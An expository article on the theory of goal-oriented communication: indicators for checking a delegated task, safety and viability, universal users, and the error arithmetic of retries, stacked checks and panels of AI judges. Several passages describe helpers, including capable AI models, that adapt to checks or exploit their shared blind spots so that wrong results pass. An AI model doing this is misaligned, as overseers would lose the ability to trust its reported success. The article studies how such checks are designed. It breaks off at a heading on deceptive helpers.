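# Checking a delegated task when the helper cannot be trusted: why success indicators are hard to design

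## What does it mean to check a result without trusting the helper?

A success indicator is a yes-or-no signal that someone who has delegated a task can use to tell whether it succeeded. It is easy to design when that person can inspect the whole result or has good reason to trust whoever produced it. The theory of goal-oriented communication, a body of work in theoretical computer science, deals with cases where neither is certain. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) gave the theory its general form in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*.

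Their recurring example is a computer that has an image to print and a working cable to a printer, but does not know which file format the printer accepts. It can send the image in one format after another. Most attempts will produce a blank sheet or a page of stray symbols, and one may produce the image. Every bit arrives exactly as the computer sent it, so the problem falls outside the theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, which deals with getting messages through noisy channels and expressly sets aside their meaning. Trying formats in turn is a reasonable solution, provided the computer can tell when a page has printed correctly.

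### The referee's verdict and the user's signal

The 2011 paper describes such situations with four roles. The *user* has the goal and is the computer in this example. The *helper*, which the paper calls the server, does what the user cannot do alone, here the printing. The *world* is everything outside the strategies that these two follow. It supplies the document, receives the printed page, and may or may not send back feedback. The *referee* looks at the states the world passes through and decides whether they count as success or failure. It is a mathematical device, and no one ever has to receive its ruling. It keeps the goal fixed while the printer varies, and it sets how strict the goal is. For example, a user who wants every page perfect, one who accepts a few spoilt sheets at the start, and one who tolerates occasional errors forever would each have a different referee.

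In the formal version of the printing task, the user may see little of the result. In each round, the world gives the user one bit of the document. The user passes that bit to the helper, a printer, in the next round, and the helper delivers it to the world in the round after that. The referee compares the bits that arrived with the bits the world handed out. None of these steps gives the user any information about the printed page. With a suitable printer, the user succeeds every time but cannot know this unless the printer or the world sends something back.

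So the user needs a stand-in for the ruling, computed from its own record of what it sent and received. Goldreich and colleagues call this a sensing function, or more plainly, an *indicator*. In an earlier version of the theory, *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) define the true goal in terms of the helper and its surroundings, without regard to the user's internal workings, whereas the user's check can draw on everything on the user's side but not on the helper's internal states. In their model of printing, this difference disappears because the printer's output is itself a message to the user, who needs no skill beyond comparing it with the document.

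Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* describes a version of this problem without machines. A tourist asks a local resident for directions in a city whose language she does not speak. She can guess what the answer meant, start walking, and try another guess if the first turns out wrong. This works only if she can recognise her destination when she gets there. If she cannot, every guess will lead her somewhere, and she will not find out that she guessed wrong. Sudan adds that it would help even more if she could roughly judge along the way how far she was from the destination.

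### What evidence each kind of goal leaves

How much a user can see depends on its goal. Goldreich and colleagues sort goals by what the referee's verdict depends on. They name three kinds but don't claim the list is complete.

Printing is a *control-oriented* goal, meaning that success depends only on what the helper does. The evidence is the effect itself, which can be hard to observe. Someone standing by the printer can compare the page with the original, but someone printing to an office across town may have only the printer's own notice that the job is complete. Juba and Sudan also describe an easier case, in which the user is searching for an object with a property it can test quickly, and the helper suggests places to look. The user examines each place itself and tests whatever it finds there, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot be mistaken for a success.

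Delegated computation, such as a laptop sending a hard calculation to a supercomputer, is an *intellectual* goal. The verdict depends only on messages between the user and the referee, so the user sees the whole question and the whole answer, but it lacks the computing power to tell whether the answer is right. A user strong enough to check any answer by redoing the calculation wouldn't need the helper, so a weaker user needs more from the helper than the answer alone. Juba and Sudan show that for some problems the user can demand a kind of proof it can follow.

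With *information-gathering* goals, the user wants to know something about the world that only the helper is in a position to observe. The example in the 2011 paper is a person who reads a forecast from a web server and decides whether to take an umbrella. More computing power would not help this user, who lacks information about the weather. In the morning, the only evidence may be the forecast itself, which is what the user needs to check. By evening the user has independent evidence of whether it rained, but this is too late for that day's decision and helps only in judging how far to rely on the same source tomorrow. The theory can accommodate such late evidence because it treats a goal as an endless series of similar jobs, in which a user can fail on a few days and still succeed overall. In a one-off decision, however, the user must know of its success before the exchange ends.

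A guessing game in the same paper shows how useful one bit of honest feedback can be. The world picks a fixed whole number. In each session the user sends a guess, and the world replies only that it was right or wrong. By keeping track of its wrong guesses, the user will eventually find the number, know that it is right, and give the same answer in every later session. Without the reply, the user could still keep track of its guesses but would never know when to stop. The reply in this game comes from the world, which has no stake in the outcome, but in most delegated work at least some of the feedback passes through the helper, and its usefulness then depends on what kind of helper is sending it.

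### Confused, faulty and hostile helpers

Goldreich and colleagues set out to overcome misunderstanding. Every printer in the class they consider would do the job for a user that sent the right format, and they describe the helper as simply there to help. The helper does not disguise its failures. A file in the wrong format may come out as a blank or garbled sheet, and it would look like the image only by an unlikely accident.

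A helper may also understand the request but sometimes make mistakes. Repeating the question can correct many of them. If a helper answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten, and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to about three in a hundred. More repetitions reduce it further. Testing the helper on questions with known answers also gives a fair estimate of how often it will be wrong on the rest.

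Neither remedy works against a helper that chooses its behaviour to pass the check. The classic account of this case comes from computer security. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast an ordinary machine, which goes wrong by accident ("Murphy's computer"), with a network under an opponent's control, whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, likewise distinguishes reliable software, which must survive random faults, from secure software, which must survive an intelligent adversary trying to make it fail.

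One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows the difference. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. The machine compared the PIN the customer typed with the one on the strip. This is a sensible test against a customer who misremembers the PIN or a stranger who picks up a lost card. But a thief with access to a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's and typed his own PIN. The PIN matched the strip, and the money came out of the victim's account, because nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account. Years of honest typing errors might never have exposed this gap, because exploiting it required someone to alter a card deliberately.

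Unlike accidental errors, which occur independently of the check, a hostile helper adapts its behaviour to it. Such a helper can answer every test question correctly and cheat on the one that matters. It can also give the same wrong answer three times, so that a majority vote confirms it. A good record on past cases is therefore weak evidence about the next one, and the designer has to ask whether any wrong result could get through, because a capable opponent will find one that can. People are bad at answering that by inspection. Even in protocols of only a few messages each, Anderson and Needham report that one serious flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another for seventeen, the latter in a protocol that Needham had helped to design.

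The helper's memory also matters. A helper that remembers earlier questions can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. If the user can reset the helper before each question, it cannot do this, because it answers each one as if it were the first. Goldreich and colleagues compare a resettable helper to a program without memory and a general one to a prover who may be cheating, and they note that computer scientists widely believe the two settings differ in power.

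A confused helper and a hostile one can give exactly the same wrong answer, so it isn't always possible to tell which kind one has and design the check to suit it. The check can't always assume goodwill either. Juba and Sudan prove that, under some technical conditions, a check meant to work with a broad enough class of unfamiliar helpers must also hold against malicious ones.

### Two ways for the signal to be wrong

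*False reassurance* is a positive reading when the task has failed. The thief's PIN produced one, and so does a completion notice from a printer with an empty tray. *Missed success* is a negative reading when the task has succeeded. Juba and Sudan allow for missed success. In their scheme, a positive reading must mean, with only a tiny chance of error, that the user has reached the goal, but reaching the goal need not produce a positive reading. Their example is a user who wants new theorems and insists on a proof of each. If the helper supplies true theorems but is unable or unwilling to write out the proofs, the user rejects them all, even though they are what it wanted.

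The two errors cause different problems for a user trying out printer formats. A false reassurance makes the user stop at the wrong format, which wastes every later print job. A missed success makes the user move past the right format, and if the indicator misses every success, the user never settles on one.

Either error is easy to avoid alone. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a signal that is always negative never reassures anyone falsely, and one that is always positive never misses a success. Neither signal is useful, and in a useful indicator, a change that reduces one error can easily increase the other. An office that accepts the printer's own notice of completion will sometimes pay for blank paper, but if it compares a scan of each page with the original, dot by dot, it will reject good pages over a speck of toner. The theory calls an indicator *safe* if it guards against false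 reassurance and *viable* if it settles on a positive reading with at least one suitable helper. It is difficult to get both properties from a single signal when the user sees only part of the world, may be too weak to judge what it does see, and cannot rule out that the helper is working against the check.

Someone who has an AI system edit code, operate websites or run laboratory equipment is in the user's position, although applying the 2011 theory to such systems is an inference that goes beyond the paper. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) is a critical review of work available by 31 August 2026. It found better evidence that these systems can act on a growing range of things than evidence that anyone can verify their success without relying on the model's own account.

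## What makes an indicator safe, and what makes it viable?

A safe indicator guards against false reassurance, and a viable one can settle on a positive reading. These descriptions don't specify how soon the reading must change, how many wrong readings are acceptable or which helpers count. The theory of goal-oriented communication settles these points in definitions written for endless series of jobs, which Goldreich and colleagues call "perpetual" goals in a 2009 draft. The user succeeds if all but a finite number of the jobs come out correctly. There is no fixed limit on spoilt pages, because that would rule out a user that needs a long time to find the printer's format.

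### A running verdict and its stand-in

The referee's verdict covers an entire endless run, so it is little help in judging an indicator partway through. Goldreich and colleagues therefore focus on goals that also have a running verdict, written R′. It equals 1 if the current state of the world looks fine, 0 if it shows a failure, and ⊥ if it is too early to tell. In a series of print jobs, R′ is ⊥ during a job and becomes 1 or 0 when the job ends.

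The whole run counts as a success (R = 1) if R′ equals 0 only finitely many times and does not stay at ⊥ forever. The second condition rules out a printer that accepts a job and never finishes it. Such a printer never produces a bad page, so it would count as a success if we counted only failures.

The indicator U′ is also either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative) at each moment, with no value for "undecided". It depends only on the user's state, whereas R′ depends on the state of the world. Each indicator is tied to one way of doing the task, such as sending every page in PostScript, so a reading of 0 suggests that this way isn't working with this helper. The same printer might do the job in another format.

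### Weak and strong versions

In the weak version of the definitions, the indicator U′ is safe with a user strategy U and a helper S if every failed run contains infinitely many negative readings. It is viable with them if every run contains only finitely many. Both conditions must hold with probability 1 over the random choices that the user, the helper and the world make during the run. They must also hold for every course the world might take, such as every sequence of documents, and from every state in which the system might start, such as one where a printer has someone else's half-finished job in its memory.

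Together, the two properties guarantee success with probability one, because a failed run would have infinitely many negative readings by safety but only finitely many by viability.

Weak safety, however, does not restrict when the warnings come. If a printer garbles every page, an indicator that turns negative only at pages 10, 100, 1,000 and so on is weakly safe because it gives infinitely many warnings, but the gaps between them grow without limit. Weak viability does not restrict timing either, so an indicator could raise false alarms for years before it settled.

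The strong version adds a time limit B. This limit may depend on the size of the task, because checking a long document can take longer than checking a single page. In the table, σₜ is the state of the whole system at round t, and σ is the entire run.

| | Safe with U and S | Viable with U and S |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If R(σ) = 0, then U′(σₜ) = 0 for infinitely many t, with probability 1 | U′(σₜ) = 0 for only finitely many t, with probability 1 |
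| Strong | If R′(σ₁) = 0, then with probability at least 2/3, either R(σ) = 1 or U′(σₜ) = 0 for some t ≤ B | With probability at least 2/3, U′(σₜ) = 1 for every t ≥ B |

Strong safety has a second clause for stalled tasks. If R′ stays at ⊥ for the first B rounds, then with probability at least 2/3 the indicator must turn negative during the next B rounds, again unless the run as a whole succeeds. A printer that never finishes a job should therefore turn the indicator negative, just as one that prints a garbled page should.

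The exception for runs that succeed is deliberate. Goldreich and colleagues also define a stricter version without it, which requires the indicator to flag an early spoilt page even if every page since has been perfect. They consider this unnecessary and think it could make indicators harder to design. For some purposes they also relax viability, limiting the total number of negative readings but no longer requiring them all to come early. This suits a helper that makes a few mistakes at unpredictable times.

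The 2/3 probability in the safety condition lets one failure in three go unflagged, but the condition applies again from every state, so the indicator gets new chances to catch a task that keeps failing. Under the stricter version, the probability that it misses five failures in a row, each more than B rounds after the last, is at most (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. A later definition lets the designer replace the 1/3 with a smaller error.

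Someone who delegates a single task has no later rounds in which to catch a failure. For such one-off goals, Goldreich and colleagues consider only the indicator's reading at the end of the exchange. The indicator is safe if the probability that the task fails and the reading is positive is at most μ, and viable if the probability of a positive reading is at least 1 − μ. Normally μ is "negligible", meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the task grows. There is no grace period, because a warning after the end is useless. The indicator may even have to give its reading slightly before the end, because a user often ends the exchange by sending the world a final message, such as its answer to a question, and needs to know whether the answer is right before sending it.

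### Every helper for safety, one helper for viability

The definitions so far concern one fixed helper, but a user who needs an indicator usually doesn't know which helper it has. Goldreich and colleagues therefore extend them to a class of possible helpers. An indicator is safe for a class if it is safe with *every* helper in it, and viable for the class if it is viable with *at least one*.

A user that sends PostScript to a printer that accepts only PDF needs to find out that the pages are wrong, so safety has to cover that printer. Requiring a positive reading there as well would make no sense. If an indicator were both safe and viable with every helper in the class, the strategy it belongs to would already succeed with all of them, and the user would have little need for an indicator.

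Viability requires so little that a viable indicator can still miss many successes. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, a 2013 overview of the theory, Juba describes a user that directs warehouse robots over a network. If the sensors have no clear view of the delivery point, the reading may stay negative even though the package is in the right place. Juba considers this acceptable as long as the user has some way to get a positive reading, such as clearing the obstruction or having another robot report the delivery. A user that gets a negative reading has a reason to look further and may discover that the task succeeded, but a user that gets a false positive has no such reason. This is another argument for holding safety to the higher standard.

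Under these definitions, an indicator fixed at 0 is safe with every helper and viable with none, because it gives infinitely many negative readings in every run. An indicator fixed at 1 never gives a negative reading, so it is viable with every helper.

Whether the indicator fixed at 1 is also unsafe depends on the class of helpers. Goldreich and colleagues note that if a strategy succeeds with every helper in a class, an indicator that always reads positive is weakly safe for that class, because there are no failures to miss. For example, an office that owns only working PostScript printers can send PostScript and assume that the pages come out. If it buys a PDF printer, that assumption becomes unsafe. Calling a check safe therefore means little unless the class of helpers is specified.

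### Two printers and one bit of feedback

The theory's smallest example of a missing indicator adds a second printer to the bit-by-bit printing task described earlier. Printer 0 copies each bit it receives, while printer 1 flips it. A user who knows which printer it has can easily use either one, by sending each bit unchanged to printer 0 or by flipping each bit before sending it to printer 1, which flips it back. Goldreich and colleagues give a more realistic version in which one printer decodes PostScript and the other PDF.

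No single strategy succeeds with both printers. The user is never told what was printed, so its record is the same with either printer and it sends the same bits. In every round, one printer produces the right bit and the other the wrong one. Over infinitely many rounds, at least one printer therefore makes infinitely many errors. Random guessing does not help, because the argument applies to each sequence of guesses separately.

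The same reasoning rules out a useful indicator. Suppose the user forwards every bit unchanged. Every bit is then right with printer 0 and wrong with printer 1, but the indicator gives the same readings in both cases because it depends only on the user's record. It therefore cannot be both viable with printer 0, which requires finitely many negative readings, and safe with printer 1, which requires infinitely many.

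In a modified version of the example, the world sends a second bit in each round, which reports whether the last printed bit satisfied the referee. Now a simple strategy works with both printers. The user starts by forwarding bits unchanged and switches to flipping them if the report in round 3 is bad. With printer 1, the user loses a few bits at the start and none after that. An indicator that repeats the world's report is both safe and viable.

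If the report came from the printer instead of the world, printer 1 could claim success every time. A user that forwarded bits unchanged would then have the same record with printer 1 as with an honest printer 0, so the argument against any useful indicator would apply again.

### What error rates leave out

People who test a check in practice usually describe it with two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that pass the check, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that do not pass. A low false-positive rate might seem to make a check safe, and a low false-negative rate might seem to make it viable.

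But a rate is an average over a collection of cases. Suppose a tester tries an indicator on 100 printers that cannot do the job, and it gives a warning with 98 of them and never with the other two. Its false-positive rate is 2%, which may be acceptable. In the theory, the indicator is still unsafe, because there are two helpers with which a failing user never gets a warning. The probability of 2/3 in the strong definition is over chance events with one fixed helper, and it has to hold for each helper separately.

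Juba describes the helper as "selected adversarially" from the set of possible helpers, so the user has to plan for the worst choice. In this example, that is one of the two printers that never trigger a warning. If the set is broad enough, it also includes helpers that behave well on ordinary jobs and whose only wrong results are ones this check cannot detect. A 2% false-positive rate measures how rare such results were among the tester's cases, not how often a helper that looks for them will find one.

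The false-positive rate depends on who produced the results, even without an opponent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed automatic checks on language models' answers. On three sets of programming tasks, the checks accepted a larger share of the more capable models' wrong programs. A false-positive rate measured with one helper may therefore underestimate the rate for a more capable one.

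Viability, by contrast, demands less than a low false-negative rate. An indicator is viable for a class of a hundred helpers if it settles on a positive reading with one of them, even if it misses every success with the other 99.

The definition for one-off goals limits the probability that the task fails *and* the reading is positive. This can be much lower than the false-positive rate, which is the share of failed jobs that get a positive reading. If a helper fails once in a thousand jobs, an indicator fixed at 1 gives false reassurance in only 0.1% of all jobs, even though every failed job passes. If the class also contains a helper that always fails, the same indicator gives false reassurance on every job that helper does, so for that helper the probability in the definition equals the false-positive rate.

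### How much a positive reading is worth

Most users still have to rely on error rates. Suppose, for example, that a check passes 2% of failed attempts and rejects 20% of successful ones.

When a check passes 80% of successful attempts and 2% of failed ones, the reliability of a pass depends on how often attempts succeed. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, 400 of the 500 successes and 10 of the 500 failures pass, so about 98% of passes are genuine. If only 5% succeed, 40 of the 50 successes and 19 of the 950 failures pass, so only about 68% of passes are genuine. If fewer than about 2.4% succeed, most passes are false.

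This is a problem for any system that keeps whatever passes its check while genuine successes become rarer. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI systems that generate and check candidate discoveries, argues that if the false-positive rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter a growing archive faster than new genuine ones. The archive also influences what the system generates next, so these errors can lead to more errors.

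**Retries.** Suppose that a helper never succeeds but may try 100 times, and that the check's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. Each attempt has a 98% chance of being rejected, so the chance that all 100 are rejected is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The helper therefore has about an 87% chance of passing at least once. By the 35th attempt, it is more likely than not to have passed.

A helper that succeeds in 5% of its attempts does better, but retrying does not make its passes more trustworthy. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one real success is over 99%. But if the user accepts the first attempt that passes, it is genuine only 68% of the time, as before, because each new attempt is also a new chance of a false pass.

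Iyengar gives a formula for this. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The probability of ending up with a correct accepted result after N independent attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

In the example, a is 0.04 and s is 0.059. The part in the second pair of brackets approaches 1 as N grows, so the ceiling is a/s, or 68%. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but only a better check or a better helper can raise the ceiling.

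Selection by majority vote can fall short in a similar way. Iyengar cites results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on MATH, a set of competition math problems. With enough samples, the model produces at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stays near 43%.

The example so far treats all tasks as equally hard. When they aren't, retries can make passes less trustworthy. Suppose the helper always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, and the user retries each task until something passes. On the first attempt, 98% of passes are genuine. Most of the tasks the helper can do pass and drop out, so the remaining tasks are mostly ones it cannot do. About 89% of passes are genuine on the second attempt, about 62% on the third, and only about 25% on the fourth.

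*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this effect in language models that repeatedly attempt tasks checked by human-written tests. Once each false pass carries a penalty, further attempts soon bring diminishing returns and can even make the outcome worse. According to the paper, this happens because the models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes are more likely on the hard ones that remain. Real tasks do vary this much in difficulty. According to Iyengar, the Llama model's average success rate on MATH problems is 27% per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

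The 87% figure also depends on the check erring independently on each attempt. Suppose instead that the check passes anything on 2% of tasks and works perfectly on the rest. The average false-positive rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at one task now have only a 2% chance of producing a false pass. At the other extreme, a helper that knows which wrong results will pass needs only one attempt. Users who know only the average rate cannot tell which case applies.

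Suppose the user adds a second check with the same error rates as the first, 2% for false reassurance and 20% for missed success, and the two checks err independently. If the user requires both to pass, false reassurance falls to 0.04% (2% of 2%), but missed success rises to 36%, because a successful attempt passes both checks only 64% of the time. If the user accepts a pass from either check, missed success falls to 4% (20% of 20%), but false reassurance rises to about 4%.

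| Rule (invented figures) | False reassurance | Missed success | Confidence after a pass if 5% of attempts succeed | Chance that a helper that never succeeds passes within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2% | 20% | 68% | 87% |
| Both of two independent checks | 0.04% | 36% | 99% | 4% |
| Either of two independent checks | 4% | 4% | 56% | 98% |
| Both of two checks with a shared blind spot | 1% | 36% | 77% | 64% |

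Requiring both indicators is better when successes are rare or the helper can retry, if the user can tolerate more missed successes. Accepting either one makes sense when a missed success is worse than a false reassurance.

The last row shows what happens when the checks are not independent. Suppose that one failed attempt in a hundred has a fault that neither check can detect. This shared fault accounts for half of the 2% of failed attempts that each check passes, and the remaining errors are independent. Both checks then pass about 1.01% of failed attempts. The second check cuts false reassurance by about half, whereas an independent one would cut it fifty-fold, and the user still misses 36% of successes. Adding more checks that miss the same fault would never bring false reassurance below 1%. Even if the shared fault affects only one failed attempt in a thousand, two checks together pass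 about 0.14% of failures, more than three times the figure for independent checks.

Shared blind spots of this kind are common among AI judges, language models that assess whether an answer is correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers fool at least six of eight judges. Independent judges would produce that result only if each accepted about 60% of wrong answers.

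A majority vote among judges can even make a pass less reliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3% of wrong answers are deceptive, and that each judge accepts a deceptive answer with a probability of two thirds but never accepts other wrong answers. A single judge then passes 2% of wrong answers, as before, while a large panel accepts almost every deceptive answer and so passes nearly 3%. If each judge accepts any correct answer with a probability of 80%, the panel accepts nearly all of them. The panel therefore increases false passes by half but true passes by only a quarter. If 5% of answers are correct, confidence after a pass falls from 68% to about 64%. Iyengar proves that, with enough attempts, extra votes lower the ceiling on confidence if and only if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The AI judges in the study meet this condition on MATH-500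 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

All these figures apply only when faults in the blind spot occur by chance. A helper that knows about the blind spot can produce such a fault every time. If it does, two checks that pass 1% of ordinary failures will pass all of its failures. Under the theory's definition, the checks are therefore not safe for any class that includes this helper.

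## What does a good indicator make possible, and why must it withstand hostile helpers?

A user with a safe and viable indicator can often get a helper it knows almost nothing about to do its task. Juba and Sudan proposed that parties without a common language can still communicate meaningfully, as long as their goals are compatible and verifiable. Goldreich and colleagues made this precise by defining a *universal user*, a strategy that achieves the goal with every helper in a given class, even though the user doesn't know which one it has.

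No strategy can succeed with a helper that is useless to everyone, so every helper in the class has to be *helpful*, meaning that at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it, whatever state the system starts in. A printer that accepts only PDF is helpful because a user that sends PDF gets its pages. But a class of helpful helpers may still have no universal user. The copying printer and the flipping printer described earlier are each helpful, yet no single strategy works with both without feedback.

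Goldreich and colleagues therefore require *guarded helpfulness*. A helper has this property, relative to a class of helpers, if some strategy achieves the goal with it and has an indicator that is viable with this helper and safe with every helper in the class. The indicator protects a user that follows the right strategy for one printer but actually has a different one.

Whether a helper has such a guard depends on the other helpers in the class. The copying printer has one when it is the only printer in the class, but loses it when a flipping printer is added. A report from the world on each printed bit restores the guard.

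### Trying strategies in order

Theorem 4.6 of the 2011 paper uses guarded helpfulness to obtain one universal user that succeeds with every helper in a class. It assumes that every helper in the class has a guard, and that the user can list the candidate strategies and compute the indicator and grace period for each. The grace period is the number of rounds after which a viable indicator has to stay positive.

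The proof constructs this user. It tries the first strategy on its list and ignores negative readings during the grace period, since they may be left over from earlier trouble. After that, it keeps the strategy until the first negative reading, then moves to the next one and begins a new grace period. With an unfamiliar printer, the user might send PostScript, then PDF, then a third format, giving each a few pages to clear the remains of the last attempt before judging the result.

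If the right strategy's indicator is viable with the helper at hand, it gives no negative readings after the grace period, so the user keeps that strategy. A safe indicator turns negative infinitely often if its strategy fails, so at least one negative reading comes after the grace period, and the user drops the strategy. Because the right strategy has a definite place on the list, the user settles on it or on an earlier strategy that also works, without having to find out which helper it has.

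This argument requires a strategy to succeed from every starting state. If the user reaches its fortieth strategy, that strategy must work even though the helper has already received meaningless messages from the previous thirty-nine. A printer that jams permanently when it receives a file in the wrong format does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not cover it.

So far we have assumed that a viable indicator never gives a false alarm after the grace period. The definition guarantees this only with probability 2/3, so the user may drop the right strategy by mistake. Goldreich and colleagues therefore have the user try strategies in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which returns to every strategy again and again. Each time the user starts the right strategy, there is at least a 2/3 chance of keeping it permanently. The chance of dropping it ten times in a row is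 below one in 59,000.

Goldreich and colleagues describe the method as "try and check" but do not recommend building it. They offer the theorem as proof that the task is feasible and as advice to designers, who should give users a way to notice when things are going wrong. The method uses the indicator only to detect failure and takes the alternatives from the list.

### What the search costs

The theorem needs only weak safety, which sets no deadline for warnings. The number of failures is then finite but has no limit that the user could know in advance. Strong safety provides one. If the right strategy is number i on the list, Bⱼ is the time limit for strategy j, and the indicators never miss their deadlines, the expected number of errors is at most

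2Bᵢ + 4(B₁ + … + Bᵢ₋₁).

With a limit of ten rounds for every strategy, this comes to 180 errors if the fifth strategy is correct and 1,980 if the fiftieth is. The user should therefore put the likeliest strategies first. If the first one is correct, keeping the others in reserve adds no errors.

A quick indicator can be more useful than the true verdict delivered late. Suppose the user receives the referee's ruling on every round, but a million rounds later. Although the rulings are all correct, a user that relies on them may make about a million errors before it drops its first bad strategy. An indicator with a ten-round limit would have exposed the same strategy within a few dozen rounds.

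Tolerating scattered false alarms also raises the bound on errors. If the right strategy can trigger up to B negative readings at unpredictable times, the user can no longer drop a strategy at the first negative reading and has to wait for more than B of them. In the proofs by Goldreich and colleagues, the bound then grows with the square of B. For B = 10, the allowance for each failed strategy rises from 40 errors to 300.

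The larger overhead comes from the length of the list, and Theorem 4.25 shows that no user can avoid it in general. Any helpful helper can be given a password, so that it ignores every message that does not begin with a particular string of ℓ bits. The helper is as useful as before to a user that knows the password, but a user that doesn't know it can try only one password per message. If the password is random and the user works for 2^(ℓ−1) rounds, it can try at most half of all passwords, so it has at least an even chance of getting no help in any of those rounds. The expected number of errors is therefore at least half of 2^(ℓ−1), or 2^(ℓ−2), and at least one password must be as bad as this average.

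That figure applies when the running verdict is always "fine" or "failed". If the verdict can also remain undecided, the same wasted rounds may count as far fewer errors, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 2^((ℓ−3)/2). This lowers the minimum from about 524,000 errors to 512 for a 21-bit password, and from about 2.2 trillion to about a million for a 43-bit password.

A better indicator would not solve this problem, because even if the user learns after every message that it has failed, each wrong guess rules out only one password. The user can do better only by knowing something about the helper. Juba describes one approach, for helpers designed with a certain population of users in mind. If the user can draw its strategies from roughly the same population, it does about as well as a typical member, apart from a fixed overhead.

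In the other approach, the user knows that a simple strategy will work. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala prove that when the job also takes a single round, finding a strategy is the same problem as online learning. In online learning, a program predicts answers and is told whether each was right, and the goal is to keep the total number of mistakes low.

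A standard learning method shows how much this can save. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate strategies, each of which replies to any message with a single bit. The user sends the bit that most of the remaining candidates would send. If the indicator turns negative, the right strategy would have sent the other bit, so the user can eliminate at least half of the candidates. After ten negative readings, only one candidate is left, whereas trying them one by one could take 1,023 negative readings.

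After a positive reading, the user rules out no strategies, because the indicator may also be positive when the right strategy would have sent something else. Juba and Vempala require this of every learning method they use. For strategies that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, their methods make a number of errors that grows only polynomially with the length of the strategy's description. They also find that yes-or-no feedback seems to allow efficient users only in very simple settings, and suggest that more complicated ones would need richer feedback.

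Practice jobs can reduce the number of failures on real ones. If the user can reset the helper before every job, Goldreich and colleagues let the user set practice jobs, starting with the smallest. A bad strategy often fails on some small case, and the user can find that case before the strategy has spoilt many large real jobs. The number of errors then stops growing with the size of the real jobs. Resetting is essential because it prevents the helper from telling practice jobs from real ones. Practice stops helping if a strategy fails only on large jobs, since every small practice job will go well.

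### When one failure is too many

In their 2009 draft, Goldreich and colleagues defend acting before one is certain. A user that waited for certainty would wait forever, whereas a user that acts on its best current guess benefits in the meantime, and its wrong guesses do "only a bounded amount of damage". The universal user learns which strategies are wrong by failing with them. This is acceptable when the task is printing, because a few spoilt pages matter little compared with an endless supply of good ones.

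The bound limits the number of failures, not their severity. Suppose a wrong command can wipe the only copy of an archive. A designer could try to account for this by having the referee count every round after the loss as a failure. But a helper counts as helpful only if the user can succeed with it from every starting state, including one in which the archive is already gone. No strategy can succeed from that state, so no helper counts as helpful and the theorem no longer applies. It covers only goals for which the user can always recover from a failure.

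For one-shot goals, Goldreich and colleagues have to relax this requirement. They exclude starting states in which the task has already ended and "doomed" states, in which it is bound to end in the next round. From any other state, the user must succeed before it stops, with probability very close to one.

A user can still try one strategy after another under these rules, as long as an attempt does not end the task. In delegated computation, for example, a laptop can send the same calculation to an unfamiliar supercomputer in many different languages, discard every reply that fails its check, and announce an answer only when one passes. Wrong attempts only waste time. But if a user can test a payment instruction only by sending the payment, trying strategies in order is not safe, however good the indicator is, because the user finds out that an attempt failed only after the money has gone.

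A user that repeats a one-shot job and wants never to fail is an intermediate case between one job and an endless series. If its probability of failure stays at one in a million, it will keep failing about once in every million jobs. Goldreich and colleagues let the user tighten its standard with each job, for example by allowing an error probability of μ/i² in job number i. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so the probability of ever failing is at most about 1.64μ. This works only if the user can make its indicator more and more reliable, which presumably takes more and more resources.

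### Can a user succeed without an indicator?

A good indicator makes a universal user possible. The converse, that every universal user has a good indicator, holds only trivially for repeated goals. Goldreich and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.5 that every universal user has an indicator that is viable and weakly safe for its class. But the indicator they construct is always positive, and it is safe here only because a universal user has no failed runs for the indicator to report.

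They also give an example of a universal user that has no feedback. The goal requires only that the right message reach the world at least once in each session, and any number of wrong messages may arrive as well. In session i, the user tries the first i strategies on its list in turn, then ends the session. If the seventh strategy is the right one for its helper, and works at once, every session from the seventh onwards succeeds, though the user never learns which strategy succeeded. An office could do the same with an unknown printer by sending each new document in one more format than the last, provided that wasted paper is acceptable and a garbled page does not count as a failure.

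One-shot goals leave no room for this, because the user has to decide when to stop. The 2011 paper states that if a user is universal for a class, its own rule for stopping is an indicator that is safe and viable for that class. With high probability the user stops only when it has achieved the goal, so stopping is a sign of success. Juba gives the result in both directions. For a one-shot goal, a strategy that works with every helper in a set exists if and only if some indicator is safe for the set and viable with each of its members.

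Even here, the necessary indicator may involve no checking. With a single printer that always works, for example, a user can send the file and stop. The requirement is harder to meet when the class of helpers is large and varied. Goldreich and colleagues add that if the class includes all helpful helpers, the stopping rule must be safe with every helper, including useless or hostile ones.

### A helpful helper that deceives

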